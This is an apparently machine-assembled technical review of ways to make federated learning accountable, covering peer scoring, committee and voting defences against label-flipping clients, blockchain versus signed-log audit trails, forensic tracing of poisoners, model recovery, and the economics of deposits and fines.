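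The scores reverse when most clients invert their labels. If three of the five clients invert their labels and also use them to judge models, the median mark is 0.80 for their own models and 0.20 for the honest ones. The honest clients' marks are then 0.60 away from the median, so those clients score 0 and lose both their money and their influence. Mugunthan and colleagues acknowledge that once half or more of the clients are malicious, the system can fail and honest clients can lose money.

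### What the experiments tested

Mugunthan and colleagues ran four experiments on two standard datasets. Adult uses census records to predict income, and KDD classifies network connections. They divided two-thirds of each dataset among the clients and kept the rest for testing. All the models were logistic regressions, scored by F1. Most tests had 50 clients and an epsilon of 0.01, a very strict privacy setting.

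The first experiment checked whether the median mark measures quality accurately. The mark differed from the F1 score on the reserved test data by less than 0.67 percentage points on average, across federations of up to 100 clients and epsilons from 0.01 to 10. Clients' marks can therefore replace a central test set when each client holds a random share of the same data.

In the second experiment, ten of the 50 clients had datasets of different sizes. The correlation between the logarithm of a client's relative dataset size and its score percentile was above 0.9 on both datasets for model, evaluation and overall scores. BlockFLow can thus pay more to clients with more data without seeing the data, but honest clients with little data earn less.

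In the third experiment, a colluding minority gave one another perfect marks. Their models seemed to get slightly better medians, but they lost more through inaccurate evaluations than they gained, so their overall scores were lower than those of honest clients (p < 10⁻³¹). Under the scoring formula, a colluder that marks a 0.80 model as perfect is off by 0.20, which reduces its evaluation score to 0.43.

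In the fourth experiment, a minority of clients trained on false data. These malicious clients either inverted their labels or invented records by drawing each feature separately from its real distribution. Their overall scores were lower than those of the honest clients (p < 10⁻²²).

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups didn't differ. These values are tiny, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps. But they don't show how large the gaps are or whether every malicious client scored below every honest one, which matters more to a client that could lose its deposit.

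The malicious clients in the fourth experiment also appear to have judged models with their false data, as in the first row of the example. No experiment tested attackers who train on false labels but judge with true ones. The experiments also left out neural networks and clients with different kinds of data. The fourth compared clients' scores but did not measure the accuracy of the resulting shared model. The experiments show that BlockFLow can distinguish crude attackers from honest clients with similar data, which is the easiest case.

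### The cost of marking everyone

Ethereum charges for computation and storage in units called gas. Mugunthan and colleagues fitted a formula to the gas that each client uses with N clients and R rounds:

gas per client = 31,913N + 542,045R + 477,050NR

The last term dominates because every client has to submit a mark for every model in every round. The cost per client therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients, and the total cost roughly in proportion to its square. For ten rounds, the formula gives:

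| Clients | Gas per client | Gas for all clients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 million | 147 million |
| 10 | 53 million | 534 million |
| 50 | 246 million | 12.3 billion |
| 100 | 486 million | 48.6 billion |

A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 gas, so a client in the 50-client federation would use about as much gas as 11,700 transfers. The cost depends on the prices of gas and ether, which both vary widely.

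*AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026), which has no peer scoring, used 829.7 million gas in total to train a model with 200 clients over 12 rounds on a local Ethereum-compatible chain. BlockFLow's formula gives about 232 billion for the same number of clients and rounds, roughly 280 times as much, although this extends the formula beyond the federations used in the experiments. AuditFL uses less gas because a coordinator scores the updates, and the contract only records them and settles the payments. However, clients have to accept the coordinator's scores unless the coordinator publishes enough information for others to recalculate them.

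Mugunthan and colleagues suggest two ways to save gas. Clients could calculate the scores off the ledger and use the contract only if someone disagrees. Or a small random panel, rather than every client, could judge each model.

### Small panels of judges

*A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes BFLC, a ledger-based system in which a small committee of clients tests everyone else's updates on their own data. Each update's score is the median of the committee's marks, and a smart contract then chooses the next committee from the clients with good scores. If 72 clients train and 18 judge, a round needs 72 × 18 = 1,296 tests, compared with 90² = 8,100 if everyone judges.

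A small panel can have a malicious majority even when most clients are honest. If the contract draws Q judges at random from J candidates, x of them malicious, the probability is

Σ C(x, i) · C(J − x, Q − i) / C(J, Q), summed over every i greater than Q/2

With 50 candidates, this gives:

| Malicious candidates | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
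| 10 (20%) | 9.8% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 15 (30%) | 21.1% | 15.2% | 5.4% |
| 20 (40%) | 34.9% | 31.0% | 22.1% |

A malicious majority on a panel controls the median, so it can give a poisoned model a perfect score or an honest model zero. If 20% of candidates are malicious and panels have five members, about two of the 50 or so models would get such a panel each round. A malicious client assigned a new panel each round would have a 39% chance of getting at least one such panel in ten rounds. Panels of 11 make this much less likely, but they save little in a federation of 20 hospitals.

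Li and colleagues calculated that attackers have a noticeable chance of controlling the committee only if they make up more than half of the participants. They assumed 1,000 participants, so the result doesn't apply to a panel of five. They also simulated colluding committee members who scored malicious updates at 90% to 100%. BFLC withstood a higher share of malicious clients than FedAvg or the coordinate-wise median. However, the malicious updates were random noise, which is easier to recognise than an update trained on false labels.

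The contract can choose the highest-scoring clients as judges. This makes it harder for attackers to join the committee, but it also favours clients whose data resemble the current judges' data. A hospital with unusual patients might never become a judge, and the committee would continue to undervalue models like that hospital's. Li and colleagues recognise that this method may make the data more uneven, but point out that random selection protects less well against attackers who behave normally until they are chosen.

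*Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025) prevents anyone from serving on the committee twice in a row, which makes collusion harder. It also takes the median of the committee's scores, then averages only the K best models. A fixed K excludes the same number of models every time, even when all the clients are honest.

### Judging groups of updates

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to judge several updates together. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, assume a trusted server that combines the updates but has no test data. The server averages the updates in small random groups and sends each average, called a sub-model, to a few clients outside the group. These clients report which classes the sub-model gets wrong. They can answer only yes or no for each class, so a malicious client can't outweigh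 the others with an enormous score.

With three judges, one report of a problem halves the sub-model's weight and two reports reduce it to zero. In a test with ten sub-models, one of them poisoned, halving its weight cut the attack's success to about 15%, but reducing it by only a quarter didn't stop the attack.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, ten of 100 clients are malicious. They put the chance that a sub-model with one poisoned update goes to three malicious judges at 0.0003. A malicious majority is much more likely. If each sub-model combines ten updates, the judges come from the other 90 clients, nine of whom are malicious, so at least two of the three judges are malicious 2.6% of the time. One honest judge is still enough to halve the poisoned sub-model's weight, which limits the damage. But the same rule lets one malicious judge halve the weight of an honest sub-model, and about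 30% of entirely honest sub-models would have at least one malicious judge.

When clients' data is uneven, Zhao and colleagues ask them which classes they have enough examples of, and assign judges accordingly. A client with no pictures of cars then doesn't have to judge how well a model recognises cars. This method would help the outlier in the BlockFLow example if it lacked certain classes, but not if its patients differed from other clinics' patients with the same diagnosis. The method also requires several clients to hold each class. If only one hospital treats a disease, nobody else can judge how its update affects the model's ability to recognise that disease.

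Grouping makes it harder to hold anyone to account. A bad mark applies to all the clients whose updates went into the sub-model, so a fine based on it would punish up to nine honest clients along with one attacker.

### When honest judges make mistakes

The calculations for random panels assume that honest judges are always right, but an honest judge with too few examples of an attacked class may not notice the attack.

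In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten randomly chosen clients test the combined model after each round. They compare its errors for each class with those of recent models and vote to reject it if the change is unusually large. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server returns to the previous model. The clients see only the combined model, so the method works with secure aggregation.

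Suppose x of the ten judges are malicious and half of the honest ones miss an attack, so (10 − x)/2 honest judges notice it. The number of votes required for rejection must be higher than x, or the malicious judges could reject good models by themselves. It must also be no higher than (10 − x)/2. Both conditions can hold only if x is less than (10 − x)/2, which means x must be below 3.33. Even this limit assumes that honest judges rarely reject a good model.

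Honest mistakes therefore make random panels much riskier. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the chance that a panel of ten has six or more malicious members is only 0.4%, but the chance that it has four or more is 11%.

Andreina and colleagues tested the system on photographs and handwritten characters. In the character test, one client relabelled an entire class and enlarged its update enough to replace the global model. When judges compared each new model with the last 20 or so accepted models, and five votes were enough to reject it, they caught every attack and rejected no good models. In the photograph test, where the attack was a backdoor, they caught every attack and rejected 2% to 3% of good models. But when the judges compared each new model with only about ten earlier ones, they missed every attack in the character test.

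An ordinary false-label client doesn't enlarge its update, so it changes the shared model much less in a single round than one that does. Its effect could build up gradually without any one change looking unusual, and these tests don't cover that case. The vote also can't show which client was responsible. Rejecting a round discards every honest client's work from that round, and a malicious client that takes part often could keep delaying training.

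*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) has clients vote on each model separately. A simple majority left little room for error in its tests, which had 20 clients, nine of them malicious. If all nine vote to accept a poisoned model, all 11 honest clients have to reject it. One mistake by an honest client ties the vote at ten to ten, and the model gets through. When one honest client missed one, majority voting caught eight of the nine poisoned models. With two such mistakes, it caught seven.

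CrowdGuard's server counts the votes by first dividing clients' complete sets of votes into two clusters by similarity and keeping the larger one. It then adopts the most common set in that cluster. One honest client's mistake no longer decides whether a model gets through, because most honest clients still agree on the full set. This approach caught all nine poisoned models in each test of the counting methods, including one in which some malicious clients accepted every model and others rejected every model.

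The judges also examine more than accuracy, running each model on their own data and comparing the outputs of all its layers with those of the current global model. Rieger and colleagues report perfect detection for a range of attacks, including random labels and swapping one class for another, except in the first round of training from a random starting model. In a test with ten clients who each held a different class, the method identified all four malicious clients and rejected no honest ones. This is stronger evidence on uneven data than BlockFLow's experiments provide, but it comes from image models, and the method needs more computation than a simple accuracy test.

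To keep the models private, CrowdGuard runs these tests in secure hardware on the clients' machines. Judging 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average. The hardware can prove that a client ran the right program, but not that it supplied true data. A malicious client can run that program on false labels and produce a misleading vote, so CrowdGuard still needs an honest majority.

### Shared test data and indirect scores

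Some recent systems make judges less dependent on their own labels by giving everyone the same data. In *FIDELIS* (2025), each client starts from the same public dataset and trains its own detector, which looks for unusual statistics in how gradients change during training. No central party supplies the detector, but someone still has to find a public dataset that suits the task.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for clients to score one another without seeing one another's models. Secure aggregation gives each client only the combined model, but a client can subtract its own update and measure how good the model is without it. It can also measure how much the combined model improves on one built from its own update alone. Both results show what the other clients contributed as a group. A client's score, called Everybody-Else, is the average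 of these measurements from all the other clients. A client can't directly raise its own score, because its own measurements don't count toward it.

The scores rank clients well but differ very little from one another. If each client's contribution simply adds to a total value V, a client that contributes x receives

((N − 2)V + x) / (N − 1)²

Suppose three clients contribute 0, 1 and 2. Their scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so if the reward is split in proportion to the scores, the client that contributed nothing receives a quarter of it. With nine clients, such a client would receive 10.9%, compared with an equal share of 11.1%. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept some reward for free-riders as a trade-off for making self-promotion harder. They subtract the lowest score from all the scores before comparing their sizes, which makes the differences clearer. A federation that used the scores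 to set payments would need a similar adjustment.

The Everybody-Else score was tested with nine clients who held similar data, one of whom flipped labels. The measure was how often the attacker had the lowest score in ten runs. Everybody-Else did better than two simpler scores that also work with secure aggregation, and nearly as well as a method that requires access to individual updates. Label flipping by several clients at once was not tested.

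The method assumes that clients don't collude and that they all have the same representative test set, which BlockFLow tries to do without. Clients can also report falsely low values to reduce others' scores. In a test with six clients, a single client accounted for between 13% and 31% of another's score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest replacing the average with a median, which would limit the effect of false reports but again require an honest majority.

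The scores that clients report can also reveal something about their data. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) has each client give a zero-knowledge proof that its loss is below a threshold, instead of reporting the loss itself. This hides the exact result, but a client that tests a model on false labels can still produce a valid proof.

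## What can a ledger record and prove about each participant?

A ledger can permanently record what each client submitted, link each submission to an account, let outsiders check what the coordinator did with it, and settle payments. If the clients trust an operator to keep a log of their signed updates, that log can do nearly all of this at lower cost. Neither the ledger nor the log can establish whether a client's labels are correct.

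### What a signed log can already do

A client commits to an update by publishing the update's hash, a short code that a standard function calculates from the file. In practice nobody can find a second file with the same code, so neither the client nor the server can swap the update later unnoticed. An ordinary log can also reveal changes to old entries if the operator calculates each round's code from that round's records and the previous code. Any such change then alters every later code, and hospitals that kept a copy will notice. A dishonest operator could still show hospitals different logs, which they would discover only by comparing them. On a ledger, the parties' computers have to agree on one version.

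Attribution depends on digital signatures. A client signs its update with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A signed update is as hard to disown in an ordinary database as on a ledger. Either way, someone who steals a hospital's key can poison the model in the hospital's name. A hospital consortium knows whom each key belongs to, but on an open ledger a key may belong to anyone.

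An auditor needs the updates, the rule and the result to replay the server's decisions, and a log can hold all three. A ledger helps more if the operator might leave something out, because clients that write to it themselves can prove they submitted on time. A signed receipt from the operator would be equally good evidence, but a dishonest operator could refuse to issue one.

A smart contract can return deposits even if the coordinator would rather keep them. Hospitals could instead ask a bank to hold the money under a contract that a court can enforce, but strangers who meet online may not have that option.

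### A round of AuditFL

Balla and Lalis designed AuditFL for strangers: anyone can join without approval. The coordinator first publishes the starting model, the deadlines, the deposit and the scoring rule, none of which it can change later, and pays into a reward pool. Each round then has four steps:

1. Ticket: a client locks up a deposit and receives a ticket to submit one update. The contract limits the number of tickets per account.
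2. Content identifier: the client trains, uploads its update to storage outside the ledger and records the file's hash against its ticket.
3. Finalisation: after the deadline, the coordinator downloads the updates, discards any in the wrong format and scores the rest. It averages those with positive scores and records the new model's hash, the refunds and the scores on the ledger.
4. Claim: clients withdraw their refunds and rewards.

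In one version of the scoring rule, a client's score s is the amount by which its update improves the model on the coordinator's test data, multiplied by a capped measure of the client's dataset size. If the update makes the model worse, the score is zero. From a reward pool R, client j receives

payment = R · sⱼ^γ / Σ s^γ

where the coordinator sets γ between 1 and 2 in advance. If the pool holds 90 tokens and three clients score 2, 1 and 0, they receive 60, 30 and 0 tokens when γ is 1, and 72, 18 and 0 when it is 2.

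A client loses its deposit only if it never submits an update, or if the coordinator can't download or read the file. A client that inverts its labels would probably score zero and earn nothing, but it would get its whole deposit back. A client that flips one class out of ten might earn a reward, because the rest of its labels still improve the model. Balla and Lalis state that AuditFL does not fully defend against poisoning, and they leave that defence to the aggregation rule.

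An auditor can download the updates, repeat the average and check that the result has the published hash. The coordinator sorts the tickets into a fixed order before averaging, because computers round off sums, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and therefore the hash. Without the coordinator's test data, the auditor can check that the payments match the scores but not that the scores are correct. A dishonest coordinator can still publish a bad model, but doing so leaves evidence.

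AuditFL used 829.7 million gas for 200 clients over 12 rounds, or about 346,000 per client per round, which is about as much as 16 plain ether transfers use. Reserving tickets and recording hashes accounted for 87% of the total. The models took up 144.9 MiB and were kept off the ledger, which stored their 0.163 MiB of hashes instead. Accuracy was the same as without AuditFL because the coordinator averaged the same updates. The test ran on a local chain, so it did not measure the delays of a public network.

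Balla and Lalis also simulated failures in a federation of 50 clients, though none involved false labels. When up to half the updates were missing, malformed or impossible to download, every round still finished and final accuracy changed by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

### An ordinary log compared with a blockchain

In *RollupFL*, Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of keeping records for an investigation after training. The server either logged a hash of every update or recorded each hash on a blockchain with the client's signature on the update. They trained a small network on handwritten digits for 20 rounds with 50 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. The accountability figures are for runs with 30% malicious clients, and the times are for FedAvg.

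| Measure | No audit | Server log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients identified | – | 65% | 95% |
| "Tamper detection" | – | 58% | 92% |
| Time per round | 44 ms | 50 ms | 137 ms |

The blockchain version looks much better, but it was also the only one with client signatures, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the ledger from the benefit of signing. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test a log of signed updates. They found that most of the extra delay came from writing to the ledger, so a signed log might offer much of the same accountability at close to the speed of the plain log.

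The percentages are also hard to interpret. A signature identifies the sender of an update but doesn't show whether the update is malicious, so signing alone can't explain why the blockchain version identified more attackers. "Tamper detection" here means the share of malicious updates the audit detected, not the share of altered records. Neither measure counts honest clients the audit wrongly accused. The attackers reversed or enlarged their updates, and Chowdhury and colleagues left label flipping to future work. They also stress that auditing doesn't stop an attack. Accuracy and the attack's success depended on the aggregation rule, whichever record they kept.

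### Proving that the server followed its rule

An auditor who replays a round has to read every client's update. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that avoids this with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. It proves that the server excluded outliers by the stated rule, without revealing the updates to whoever checks the proof.

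A client commits to a number m by publishing

c = m · G + o · H

where G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and o is a random number that hides m. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so anyone can calculate a commitment to the total of all the updates without seeing any of them. A round works as follows:

1. Each client scales its update to length 1. It publishes a commitment to every number in the update and to its original length, then sends the numbers themselves to the server.
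2. The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction, w̄. It compares each client's update wᵢ with w̄ using the cosine.
3. It keeps the clients whose cosine is at least a public threshold T. For each client it publishes a commitment to 1 if it kept the client and 0 if it did not.
4. It averages the updates it kept, at their original lengths, and publishes the result with proofs that it carried out steps 2 to 4 correctly.

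Square roots and divisions are expensive to prove, so the server proves an equivalent pair of conditions:

w̄ · wᵢ ≥ 0 and (w̄ · wᵢ)² ≥ T² · ‖w̄‖²

Suppose three clients send (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). Their sum is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, so their cosines with the sum are 0.8, 1 and −0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the server should exclude the third client, whose update points against the sum, as an update from inverted labels often does. That client passes the squared condition, because 0.64 is more than 0.25, but fails the condition that w̄ · wᵢ must not be negative.

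Anyone checking the proof also confirms that it covers every signed commitment published before the deadline, so the server can't secretly leave out a client. This requires publishing the commitments where nobody can delete them. A ledger would work, but clients that know one another could instead broadcast their commitments to the whole group.

The server still sees every update in full. Outsiders can't learn which clients it excluded or how many, and even an excluded client can't tell that it was excluded. This stops attackers from learning how close they came to the threshold, but it also prevents an honest client with an unusual update from contesting its exclusion. The protocol therefore holds the server to account much more than the clients.

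The server could prove that it had applied a rule correctly even if the rule was unfair. In one variant, the threshold is the average cosine, and Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that this split could exclude up to half the clients when all of them are honest.

With a fixed threshold, the method classified every client correctly in a test of label flipping on handwritten characters, where 10% to 40% of the 30 clients were malicious. Across six attacks and three datasets, it lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. The proofs took minutes to produce and check, and hundreds of megabytes to store. Most of this time and storage grows in proportion to the number of clients times the number of parameters. Each commitment takes about 29 bytes on the curve used in the prototype, so a client with a million-parameter model would publish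 about 29 MB of commitments per round, not counting proofs.

### Proving that the server chose clients at random

The server can also abuse its choice of who takes part in each round. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) shows how this defeats secure aggregation. A server that selects one victim and several accomplices can subtract the accomplices' updates from the total to find the victim's. Without accomplices, it can approximate the victim's update by running one round with the victim and another with the same group minus the victim, then taking the difference. In a test with 50 clients, an attacker using this approximation could correctly tell whether a given photograph was in the victim's training data 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

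One proposed remedy for manipulated client selection takes a random number from a ledger in each round. Each client enters the number and its private key into a verifiable random function, which produces an unpredictable output and a proof that the client calculated it correctly. The output determines whether the client takes part. A simple public formula based on clients' registered keys would be easier to manipulate, because accomplices could register last and try different keys until they found ones the formula would select.

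Random selection also makes it harder for a dishonest operator to fill a round with clients that use false labels. A log that the operator controls is no substitute, because the operator is the suspect. The random number could come from any public source that the operator can't influence. This protection matters less to a hospital consortium where every member takes part in every round.

### Why no record can prove that a label is true

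Suppose a clinic swaps the labels of its diabetic and healthy patients, publishes a hash that commits it to those records, and trains on them as instructed. It could also produce a zero-knowledge proof that its update came from running the agreed program on the committed data. The signature, hash and proof would all be valid, but none of them checks whether a patient actually has diabetes.

Detectors that check for departures from the protocol have the same limit. FLDetector, for example, looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that it cannot detect clients that falsify their data but follow the training algorithm.

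Commitments can still help an outside audit, because they stop the clinic from correcting its labels when it hears that inspectors are coming. If it committed to each record separately, inspectors could ask it to reveal a random sample and compare the labels with the original laboratory reports. When a share φ of a large set of labels is false, a sample of n records contains at least one false label with probability 1 − (1 − φ)ⁿ. A single record would expose a clinic that inverted every label. Ten records would expose a clinic with 20% false labels 89% of the time, and a clinic with 5% false labels 40% of the time.

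Such an audit would also need the proof of training, because without it the clinic could commit to true records and train on false ones. It would require access to medical records, and it would fail if the laboratory reports were also false. It could prove that labels were wrong, but not that anyone had falsified them.

### Tracing a culprit from stored updates

If the server keeps clients' updates, it can investigate after someone notices that the finished model makes a suspicious mistake. Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics for this purpose. It starts from one misclassified example x and the wrong label y that the model gave it. For each client i, the server calculates

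sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ · ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Here wₜ is the global model in a stored round t, gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the client's update and αₜ is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ℓ shows which changes to the model would make the wrong answer less likely. A client with a large positive score therefore sent updates that made the wrong answer more likely.

An honest client with many examples of class y also gets a high score, because its updates make y more likely for all kinds of input. So the server calculates a second score using a random input labelled y. These honest clients score highly on both, while attackers should score highly only on the original example. The server groups the clients by their two scores and flags as attackers those whose second score is low relative to the first.

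Most tests had 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. In one test, the malicious clients added a small pattern to copies of their photographs, gave the copies a false label and trained normally. FLForensics classified all 100 clients correctly. FLDetector missed 85% of the malicious clients and flagged 54% of the honest ones. Across five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics flagged at most 3.8% of the honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones.

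These results are strong evidence that the method can trace backdoors, but Jia and colleagues didn't test clients that relabel a whole class or invert every label. A client that relabels all its circles as donuts might be harder to tell from an honest client with many donuts, because its extra "donut" labels could raise both scores. The method is also meant only for targeted attacks.

An investigation can implicate honest clients if it starts from a misclassification that no attack caused. When the pattern was too small for the attack to work, FLForensics missed every malicious client and wrongly flagged ten of the 80 honest clients (12.5%). Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the clients' scores for the misclassified example differ from those for the random input. The server would need to confirm that an attack caused the error before anyone imposes a fine.

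Tracing requires the clients' updates, but not a ledger. With a small network trained on photographs, storing 100 clients' updates from every tenth round took 15.2 GB, so a network with a hundred times as many parameters would need about 1.5 TB. AuditFL assumes that files remain available only during the relevant round, and a hash is little use to an investigator without the file. If the server keeps the files, clients' signatures prevent it from altering an update to frame someone.

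### Rebuilding the model without the culprit

Once the server has identified the malicious clients, it can train a new model without them, but this means asking all the others to repeat their work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, use stored updates to avoid most of it. The server starts again from a fresh model and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

estimated update = old update + H · (new model − old model)

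The matrix H approximates how the client's update changes as the model changes, and the server estimates it from the client's earlier updates. Because errors build up, clients still calculate real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires about 223 real updates per client, 89% fewer than if the client calculated one every round.

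In a test on handwritten digits with 40 malicious clients out of 100, a backdoor worked every time on the original model. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1%, with a test error rate of 7%. Retraining from scratch gave the same results, but FedRecover saved clients an average of 88% of that work. Reusing the old updates without adjusting them produced models hardly better than guessing.

Cao and colleagues also tested an untargeted attack with crafted updates and varied how accurately the server identified the attackers. FedRecover usually matched retraining even when the server missed up to half of the malicious clients or wrongly removed up to half of the honest ones. It did not match retraining when the server used FedAvg and missed 40% or more of the attackers. Wrongly excluding an honest client is still harmful, because neither FedRecover nor retraining can recover what the model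 would have learned from that client's data.

Both methods require the server to read and keep individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the archive creates a new privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training. A long-lived archive may also conflict with laws on erasing personal data.

### What drug companies did with a ledger

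The best-known industrial federation with a ledger was MELLODDY, in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how chemical compounds behave. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the companies' data covered more than 21 million compounds and 2.6 billion measurements, and all ten companies' models improved modestly. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) reports that the platform had by then run in production for three years.

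Only the partners could use the ledger, which ran on software called Substra. Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) compared it to a bank statement, because it listed every activity so that partners could check afterwards what had happened to their data. The competing companies therefore shared a record of which operations ran, but they could not use it to check whether a partner's laboratory measurements were correct.

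Substra has since dropped the ledger. Substra's *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning* had promised a permanent audit trail without a single trusted party. In February 2024, Substra's developers archived *hlf-k8s*, the component that set up the ledger, and version 0.34.0 was the last to use it. A central program, which Substra describes as the "single source of truth" for the participating organisations, now coordinates the work. In standalone mode, it keeps its records in an ordinary database.

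The change fits what Kuo and colleagues heard in their interviews, where every deployment relied on a trusted coordinator and legal contracts, but it doesn't prove that the ledger failed in MELLODDY. Companies that know one another and can sue may not need a ledger to establish who submitted what.

A shared record could be more useful when the coordinator is also a competitor. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, a platform on which Eli Lilly lets other drug companies use some of its models and in return trains those models on their data. One of those companies might want a record that Lilly can't rewrite, even if it trusts the other participants' labels.

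## Do deposits and fines deter cheating, and whom do they hit?

A deposit can deter a client that cheats for money, provided the detector flags cheating clients much more often than honest ones. With a poor detector, the deposit must be so large that honest clients would be better off not taking part. Wrongful fines fall mainly on honest clients with unusual data. An attacker who wants to ruin the model may just pay the fine.

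### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose each client locks up a deposit D and earns a reward r, and loses both if the detector accuses it. The detector accuses cheats with probability q and honest clients with probability a. Cheating brings a gain g, such as a competitor's bribe or the saved cost of careful labelling. On average, a client receives

honest: r − a(r + D)

cheating: g + r − q(r + D)

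Cheating therefore does not pay when

(q − a)(r + D) > g

A client has r + D at risk. The table shows how large this sum must be to deter cheating that gains 100.

| Detector | Cheats accused (q) | Honest clients accused (a) | Amount needed at risk | Honest client's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 5% | 133 | 7 |
| Poor | 30% | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |

Honest clients must also be willing to join. If honest work costs a client c, joining is worthwhile only when

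r − a(r + D) ≥ c

With a reward of 50 and a cost of 30, a client can have up to 400 at risk under the good detector. Any deposit between about 84 and 350 then deters cheats and still leaves honest clients better off. Under the poor detector the limit is only 100, a tenth of what is needed to deter cheats. To deter cheats and leave honest clients better off with that detector, the operator would have to pay at least 230 for work that costs 30.

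Existing systems differ in how much a client can lose. Under AuditFL's rules, a client with false labels risks only its reward. BlockFlow's rules make even an honest client lose money if its score is low, whether or not anyone accuses it.

The calculation also assumes that every honest client is equally likely to be accused, although a detector accuses some far more often than others. If the good detector accuses a hospital with unusual patients 40% of the time, that hospital loses 53 on average, more than its whole reward. At 80%, it pays the fine as often as a cheat does, so the fine gives it no reason to be honest.

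### Why most of the accused can be honest

Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients cheat, and a detector flags 95% of cheaters and 5% of honest clients. It flags 19 cheaters and 49 honest clients, so 72% of the clients it flags are honest. If fines then persuade all but two of the cheaters to stop, the detector flags about two cheaters and 50 honest clients, so almost all the fines fall on honest clients.

In a federation of ten hospitals with one cheat, about two in three of the same detector's flags would be correct. Many small federations will have no cheats, so any fine they impose will be a mistake.

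Requiring several accusations before a fine removes most chance errors. Suppose the detector's errors are independent from round to round. If every accusation leads to a fine, an honest client with a 5% risk per round has a 40% chance of at least one fine over ten rounds. If a fine requires accusations in three rounds out of five, the system fines nearly all 20 cheats and only about one honest client. But if the 49 honest clients wrongly accused in a round are hospitals with unusual patients, the same 49 may look suspicious in every round and all be fined.

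### Appeals, graded fines and equal pay

An appeal can use evidence the detector lacks, such as a comparison between a sample of the client's labels and the original laboratory reports. Suppose appeals clear 90% of the flagged honest clients and, by mistake, 5% of the flagged cheats. The number of honest clients fined falls from 49 to about five, while 18 of the 19 cheats still pay. The gap between a cheat's chance of being fined and an honest client's, q − a, stays at about 0.90, so the deposit can stay the same size. Inspectors would examine only the 68 flagged clients instead of all 1,000, but they would need access to private records.

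Graded fines limit how much honest clients lose to occasional false accusations. A federation might take 10% of the deposit after one accusation, another 30% after a second and the rest after a third. Over ten rounds, only about 1.2% of honest clients with a 5% risk of being accused per round would lose the whole deposit. Hospitals with unusual patients would still lose theirs, however, and an attacker who cheats only in the last round would lose just a tenth.

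Paying every client above a quality threshold the same amount would stop a small honest clinic from earning less than a large one just because its model is slightly worse. It would also give clients less reason to lower competitors' scores. But a client that flips one class in ten might pass and collect full pay, and someone with ten accounts could collect ten rewards. A hospital whose unusual data put it below the threshold would get nothing.

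### Fining everyone in a bad round

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, simulated a federation in which clients stake tokens on their models and votes. FLock.io, a blockchain company, partly funded the work. Each of the 50 clients starts with 64 tokens, and each round has four steps:

1. The system picks five clients at random as proposers. They stake a fixed number of tokens and train.
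2. The other 45 clients stake tokens and test the average of the five models on their own private data. They vote to reject it if their score has fallen by more than 5% since the previous round.
3. If a majority accepts, the average becomes the new global model, and the proposers keep their stakes and share any tokens that earlier proposers lost. Otherwise, the system discards the average and all five proposers lose their stakes.
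4. Voters in the minority lose their stakes to the majority.

The system permanently removes any client that can't post a stake. In the tests, malicious proposers trained on wrong labels but kept their models close to the previous global model. The table gives accuracy at predicting loan defaults, which was 97.5% without malicious clients.

| Malicious clients | FedAvg | With stakes and voting |
|---|---|---|
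| 10% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| 30% | 80.1% | 95.2% |
| 40% | 70.9% | 95.5% |

The system also worked on chest X-rays, where the data differed from client to client. With 40% of clients malicious, it scored 0.673 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, while FedAvg scored 0.483. The score without an attack was 0.695.

These results show that rejecting bad rounds protects the model, but not how much the fines contributed. Dong and colleagues did not test voting without stakes, and raising the proposers' stake from 2 to 32 tokens made little difference to final accuracy.

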